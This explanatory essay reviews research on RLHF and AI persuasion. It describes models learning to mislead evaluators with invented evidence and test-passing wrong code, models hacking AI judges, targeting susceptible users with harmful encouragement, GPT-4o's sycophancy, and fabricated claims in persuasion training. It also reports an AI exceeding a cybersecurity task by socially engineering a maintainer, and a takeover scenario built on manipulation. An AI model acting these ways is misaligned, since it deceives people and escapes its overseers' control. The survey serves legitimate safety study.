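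For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing these two tests correlated with people's judgments (0.59) almost as well as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness, which meant passing an average of 34 tests, correlated less well with people's judgments (0.49).

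Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness hardly changed. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
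| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. In programming, approvals and mistaken judgments rose by almost the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to incorrect ones.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, which means a few gullible people weren't responsible. The programming result is the least certain of the three set-ups by this measure (p = 0.049), because only ten people took part.

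### What the models learned to do

On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later inventions were more convincing. One answer contained made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained models also picked real quotations that seemed to support the wrong option. Before RLHF, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made its mistake easier to notice. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

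Wrong programs also became harder to catch after RLHF. Before it, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the evaluators wrote those tests after training. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, while the one written before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the first human-written test. Wrong programs written after RLHF also contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first, and their code was more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on testing instead of reading it.

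These tactics depend on how people check answers. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on complicated ones will seem correct to an evaluator who tries only simple inputs.

To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers rose much less than when the reward imitated human judgment. For programs, evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

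The comparison is harder to interpret for reading. The correctness reward depended only on which option the model chose, so it did not encourage good arguments. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. They approved fewer wrong answers partly because the model argued poorly, and it would have defended right answers poorly too.

### A deception detector that failed

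Such a model might be detectable from its internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, and tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that they and other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. They built the probe from the difference between the model's activity when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. The probe ranked a flawed program as more suspect than a good one 99.3% of the time.

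Wen and colleagues replaced this detector with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result. The network still worked well on the sleeper agent, but did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model. The sleeper agent has a trigger that switches it between two modes of behaviour, which probably gives a probe a distinctive pattern to detect. A model that has gradually learned a more convincing style has no such switch. It may not internally represent that its answer is wrong, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to detect. Success at finding planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find deception that training produced by accident.

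### The dispute over the set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard use of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the study, but when they reran its code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers to the reading questions.

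The reason was in the code, which gave the model only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Since the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

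Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both networks the full story. This required a newer language model that could process longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or on answering before reasoning, as well as on the missing text.

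In their reply, the original researchers defend the flawed reward models as intentional. They argue that real raters with little time can't check a long text either, and that training software commonly cuts texts short. They also point out that they never rewarded or demonstrated deception towards people. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentioned these restrictions, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other ways to check an argument.

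The critics are right that the reading experiment shows little about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. When the model had the information it needed to answer correctly and the judge could recognize a correct answer, the model became more accurate. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, and their criticism doesn't refute the original finding that arguments the model had developed against a judge without the passage misled human evaluators who had the full passage.

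The programming experiment is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without these limits.

The two reading experiments together suggest that a model turns to persuasion when it can't find the right answer, much as Leela has to rely on its opponent's mistakes when it starts without its queen. If so, the problem should be worst on tasks that are too hard for the model and that raters can't check.

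*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF can increase both approval and misleading language. After this training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test about selling products, the same training produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements).

### Other models as judges

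Developers increasingly use a language model as the rater because it is cheaper than a person. This lets researchers test whether training produces misleading answers even when no human rates them.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school math problems. The judge read each problem and proposed solution and estimated whether the final answer was correct. It had everything it needed to check the solution except the official answer, unlike the reward models in the reading task. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

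| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Official answers | 61% → 65% | – |

Every judge came to accept more of the model's answers, but none made the model noticeably more accurate. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on a larger set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). An even smaller model gained too little from the official answers to allow the same comparison. But with a judge of 1 billion parameters, that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept all its answers.

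The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent and mostly sound. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Wang found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less, but even the best of the main judges accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training.

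Since no people took part, being fooled by convincing wrong answers can't be purely a human weakness. Such answers work on any judge that recognizes plausible solutions more easily than correct ones. Some of what Wen's models learned would probably have fooled a machine of similar ability, so the result does not measure an advantage specific to human judges. Measuring that advantage would require a non-human judge as accurate as the evaluators were before RLHF, and none of these studies includes one.

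*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which of a judge's errors a model picks up. In 814 training runs, models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a single false answer, the model memorized it only for that question. Consistent errors spread to new questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then answered "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about such capitals. Training had not erased the knowledge, since the model got 94% right when the researchers blocked that response. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem.

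If human raters affect models in the same way, their isolated mistakes may matter little, but mistakes that many raters share could change a model's behaviour well beyond the questions they rated. Similarly, chess and poker programs could exploit strangers only through weaknesses that many players share.

One possible remedy is to help the judge by having an opponent argue against the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued alone before a weakened judge began using impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent made the judge harder to fool, and further rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weak.

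### Finding the susceptible users

A model in ordinary RLHF usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the reward comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

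The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model whose developers had already given it safety training. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation and rated its replies. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the model towards the replies that these users liked and away from those they disliked.

| Conversation | Why users gave misleading ratings | What the model learned |
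|---|---|---|
| Therapy | They wanted support for harmful wishes, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the wishes |
| Booking a trip | They couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | They enjoyed the action at first | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | They liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

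At first, all the simulated users could be won over in these ways, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model learned to target these users whether their descriptions differed in gullibility or in other ways.

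Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement, which gains one point of approval from each of them and loses one from anyone else. A model that encourages everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user, while a model that encourages only the susceptible users gains an average of 0.02. As long as the model can tell the two groups apart, targeting raises approval however small the susceptible group is, although a very small group may provide too few examples to learn from.

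This is a form of opponent modeling. In one respect it goes further than Leela's odds networks, which treat every opponent as the average imitated human.

The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, which is harder for a filter or a user to flag as harmful.

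Ordinary safety tests could miss the harm and were sometimes misleading. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). With 2% of users susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores even where it hadn't reduced the harm. The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide to harm, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

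All of these experiments were simulations in which language models, instructed what to like, played the susceptible users. Williams and colleagues concede that the conversations about risky actions were unrealistic. The experiments show that quite a simple training method can teach a model to identify people who would reward harmful advice, if such people exist and reveal it in what they write. They don't show how many real people would do so. Similar behaviour emerged in another family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

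### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that went wrong in a related way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy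 in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, the new version generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched it.

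The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the added signal had trained the model to win. The expert testers had a better chance because they asked how the model ought to behave, not whether they enjoyed talking to it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

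The episode shows that feedback from real users can push a deployed model towards pleasing people in ways that harm them. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a version trained without the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general mechanism mathematically, showing how preference data can tilt a reward towards agreement and how the model trained on that reward then becomes more agreeable.

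GPT-4o's flattery was also easier to notice than the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulations. It was widespread enough for OpenAI to recognize it within two days of the full release. If a model had flattered only one user in fifty, its average behaviour would have looked almost normal, and the users best able to report the flattery would have been the ones who liked it.

### Making persuasion the goal

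In all these cases persuasion was a side effect, but some developers may want it, for example in a model that negotiates prices. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade and counted how often the models used dishonest or coercive methods.

The material came from 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. The model in training played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. Another language model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

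For a model with 4 billion parameters, training raised the average shift in a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also made up more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

Logical argument was associated with larger shifts, but so were misrepresenting evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. One might expect a juror with the case file open to penalize claims that weren't in it. This juror was a language model, so people might react differently.

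In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one other language model also became better at persuading two models from other developers, so it had evidently learned more than the quirks of one listener. Larger models without this training were still more persuasive.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether invented claims were true. As training went on, the models got worse at identifying the claims as false, especially while playing the prosecutor. Some of the false claims were therefore mistakes rather than lies, which fits the suggestion that a probe may fail because the model doesn't detect its own error.

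Extra training made the models nearly perfect at spotting invented claims, but they still used about as many dishonest or coercive methods as before. Explaining the forbidden methods in the instructions helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Deducting reward for each forbidden method cut their use by more than half, though the juror's shift then grew by only about 27%. Combining the penalty with instructions and a stronger model's examples of honest persuasion worked best. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this cut the use of forbidden methods by 72%, and the juror's shift still grew by 31%.

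## Conversational persuasion

Wei's model prosecutors argued before a juror that was also a language model. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a bolder claim about persuading people, predicting that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before superhuman general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post. Two years later, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

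The post doesn't explain how AI would do this. AI might find each person's psychological weak points, such as a fear or a grudge that moves one listener but has no effect on another. The earlier cases make this plausible. Dezfouli's AI adversaries steered people after training on an imitation of them, and the chatbot in Williams's simulations identified the 2% of users who would reward harmful advice. A popular chatbot also has more conversations in a day than a salesperson has in a lifetime, so its developers could learn what works on whom. This requires little skill at science or mathematics, so AI could learn it before becoming superhuman in general.

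If AI persuades in this way, it should be more persuasive when it has more information about its listener, and its messages should persuade more than a skilled person's messages of the same length. Experiments have tested both predictions.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the study.

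In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, and the persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between the two groups. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had an average effect of about 13 points.

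| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Yet in the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. The method pulls unusual individuals' estimates towards their group's average, but even without that adjustment, no more humans beat the AI than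 would be expected by chance.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and contained more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

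### Slowing the AI down

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, an obvious advantage over the debaters, whose messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a restricted version that matched the debaters' approximate message length and response time. It had no lead over the coached debaters (the difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one. Both versions kept people talking for about the same number of exchanges, so the unrestricted AI didn't do better simply by having longer conversations.

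With fifty words, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, who had practised against it. This is impressive, but it is evidence of expert skill rather than a secret method, because an AI that knew its listener's psychological weaknesses should have been more persuasive than the debaters.

The longer messages mostly added information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, no clear difference between AI and people remained. The AI's lead was also somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue, which is consistent with it telling them things they hadn't heard. The human persuaders who relied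 mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

These results don't settle the question, because in all three experiments the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, which earlier work had found most effective. An AI following that instruction will be less persuasive when it has less room for information. The experiment shows that this strategy needs many words, but leaves open whether a different one could do more in fifty. The restriction also affected more than the number of facts, since listeners felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed the conversation less, though these ratings fell only about half as much as those for how much they had learned.

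Giving people many claims may exploit the limit on how fast they can check facts. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when more of the claims were false, listeners were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

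The researchers suggest several reasons why making more claims might persuade people more. Each claim may add a little evidence, in which case a careful reasoner would also be more persuaded. People may also take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds hard to resist. The AI would then still be finding individual weak points, but by trying many arguments rather than by understanding the person. The data don't show which of these explanations are correct.

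### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured behavior instead of opinions. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The stakes were low, and the canvassers had to type, which may not suit skills they learned by talking to people. But they were working for a cause their firm knew well.

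The volume of information is a weaker explanation here. This experiment did not test a slowed-down AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions. Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals. The largest gaps were for helping people plan how to give and for building on small commitments, which are closer to salesmanship than to argument. However, people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about the persuader highly.

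Most of the effects had faded when the researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither group had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### What makes a model more persuasive

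The instruction to use information came from a larger study a year earlier. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They measured persuasion in much the same way, and varied the models, their training and their instructions.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
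|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, models already tuned by their developers | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

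Bigger models were more persuasive, but training after the initial stage mattered at least as much. The reward-model method raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone who can't afford a large model could still build a persuasive small one.

That method is also the closest in these studies to how Leela's odds networks were trained. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a network that predicts how far a person's opinion will move. During each new conversation, the language model drafted at least 12 replies and the network chose the most promising. The network was in effect an opponent model, and because it was trained on records of people changing their minds, it could have learned what people are susceptible to.

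The network chose replies with more information, but only about 1.15 extra claims per conversation. Comparisons between instructions suggest that each extra claim adds about 0.3 points, so those claims would explain only 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The network may have chosen more relevant claims, or it may have chosen replies that persuaded for reasons other than information. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for only 44% of the differences in persuasive effect. However, the network could choose only among replies that the model would have written anyway. Leela's networks could learn moves that no ordinary engine would play, but this method had little chance of finding equally strange ways to persuade.

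Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions, several of them based on psychological research. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Two psychological methods did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and personal stories. If models persuaded people mainly by exploiting hidden weaknesses, we would expect such methods to do better. But the models may have carried them out badly, and general instructions are not the same as a tactic aimed at one person.

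The more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, this share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. Its developers' changes had made it more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who were initially opposed by 26.5 points, but that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

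However, false claims don't seem to explain the success. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones and continues with worse ones. This is still bad for the listener, because the pressure to persuade doesn't reward the model for stopping.

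### Does it help to know the listener?

Personal information gave the models in that study an average gain of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried three methods. They gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included nine further facts such as age and party, and gave all of this information to the reward model. No method gained a full point in any experiment.

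Other studies, by contrast, suggest that AI is more persuasive when it can tailor its arguments to a person. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes how, in some debates, each debater received basic facts about the opponent, such as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates* reports that GPT-4's advantage over people was strongest when it could use these facts. Without them, it did about as well as a human debater. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

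Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the disagreement may come from researchers meaning different things by personalization. A profile of someone's personality could well be more useful than a list of demographic facts. The setting probably matters too. A model writing a single message has no information about the reader beyond the profile. In a conversation, it can respond to whatever the person says, so it may get most of the benefit of knowing the listener even without personal data.

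Salvi's result is also a slightly different comparison, between an AI and people, and a fairly modest improvement can move an AI from level with people to ahead of them. Hackenburg's team compared the same models with and without the personal data, in a far larger sample. Their estimate of a small effect is the better one for ordinary personal facts in a short political conversation.

However, an average gain of 0.4 points could mean that personalization moved everyone by 0.4 points, or that it moved one person in fifty by 20 points and had no effect on the others. A search for individual weak points would produce the second pattern, as it did among Williams's simulated users. Also, none of these studies gave the AI months of private conversation with a person, as long-term users give a chatbot.

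### Arguing for wrong answers

Good persuasion is easier to tell from bad on a quiz than on political opinions, because quiz questions have correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten questions with two possible answers each, while a persuader argued for one of the answers in a chat. The researchers randomly chose whether the persuader argued for the right answer or the wrong one. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them.

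| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than people whether it was helping or misleading its listeners, and by a similar margin. Its odds of persuading them were about 1.4 times those of human persuaders when the answer was right and 1.5 times when it was wrong. Measured in points, its lead was larger when it was misleading people, at about 10 compared with 3.5. This is because right answers were much easier to defend, and listeners followed correct advice so often that there was little room for a lead.

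Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won because it expressed more conviction. In the 2026 political experiments, however, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce its lead. Conviction may matter more when people are guessing at trivia than when they are discussing a policy.

Manipulation is broader than deceiving someone about a quiz answer. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal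 but was told not to deceive them. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

The model used manipulative tactics when instructed, and it changed what people believed and did. But using the tactics more often didn't consistently bring more success. In Sabour's trial, too, psychological strategies made the manipulative agents no more effective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites that trial and tests an interface that shows users which tactics a chatbot is using on them. Such a warning helps only if people who notice manipulation can also resist it, so *AI Watchdog* (2026) measures noticing and resisting separately.

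These results count against the idea that today's models have a set of psychological tactics that reliably work on people. They are weaker evidence about what a model could learn. In a count of tactics, a clumsy appeal to fear counts the same as one that suits the listener perfectly, and a good manipulator might need only one well-suited appeal. Akbulut and colleagues also found significant differences between countries and between subjects. If people's weaknesses vary that much, a system would have to learn them separately for each group or person.

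### Persuasion outside experiments

All these participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats expert persuaders in studies but argues that there is no evidence of this power elsewhere, even though every political campaign could use it. The first obstacle is getting people to listen. For example, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026; roughly, "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you"), which summarizes a report in *Science*.

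At that rate, a conversation that moves each listener by 13 points would move the average opinion of the 8,000 by about 0.1 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI with campaign advertisements and presents it as a powerful alternative, but unlike an advertisement, a conversation with AI needs someone willing to take part for a quarter of an hour.

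Real persuaders also face opposition. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 debated 20 experienced human debaters in front of independent raters and won 51.2% of 100 debates. The even score may reflect the model's limits, since it is older than most of those in the 2026 study. It may also reflect how much harder it is to persuade people when an opponent can reply.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion to Tadepalli's, but with a broader idea of persuasion that includes building relationships and directing people's attention. In a later article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch places AI's social influence within the human range today but thinks it could soon exceed that range. Linch also considers this ability central to many of the earliest ways AI could take over. An AI attempting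 a takeover might need to persuade only a few people in the right positions, so a low average response from the public would offer little reassurance.

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a minor case involving a model assigned a cybersecurity challenge. The model went beyond its task and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

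### Good reasons and earned trust

In *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, sees the 2025 experiments as good news for human reason because evidence worked better than psychological tricks. He writes that no "Words of Power" unlock people's minds. In his view, models persuade as people do, by giving reasons, and they have to work with the same facts as every other advocate. He expects that people will learn to trust models less if they start to spread falsehoods. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes a similar argument he made about the 2026 study. If persuasion requires evidence, he argues, what people end up believing will depend on what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

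Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the same distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which doesn't.

The experiments support part of this. People did respond to information, and in the quiz they followed good advice about twice as often as bad advice. But being given reasons protects people only if they can check them, and listeners in the 2026 study mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A persuader can also mislead people with true statements by leaving out relevant facts. In most of these experiments, people heard from only one side. Stafford expects competing voices to correct this over time, which is reasonable for a public debate about immigration but less so for a private conversation that no one else can read.

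People's trust in AI persuaders might fade over time. In Liu's quiz, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while the human persuaders did not. But Claude had to defend the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people good reason to become suspicious. They would not have that reason with an adviser that is nearly always right.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people should picture a persuasive AI as a trusted assistant rather than a salesman. In its main example, an AI whose surprising advice has often proved correct tells a politician that a long-standing human aide is disloyal. A remark by the chief of staff, an AI-fabricated think-tank report, and many emails from constituents, only some of them real, seem to support the claim. The politician never treats it as an attempt at persuasion.

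This could work even on someone with no psychological weakness. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 10% chance that the aide is disloyal, and the AI has judged such questions correctly 99% of the time, whether the true answer was yes or no. If the AI now reports disloyalty, the rules of probability imply that the politician should raise the estimate to about 92%. The AI's record is enough to persuade the politician without many arguments or a hidden fear to exploit. A careful machine in the politician's place would make the same mistake, so this would not be a human-specific advantage in the strict sense, though it would still be dangerous to people.

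The essay assumes the worst about the AI's motives, and it accepts that no adviser could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. Rival AI systems might also expose the lie, although the author doubts they would always have the motive or opportunity. A politician who refuses to trust the AI and checks everything will also be slower than one who doesn't.

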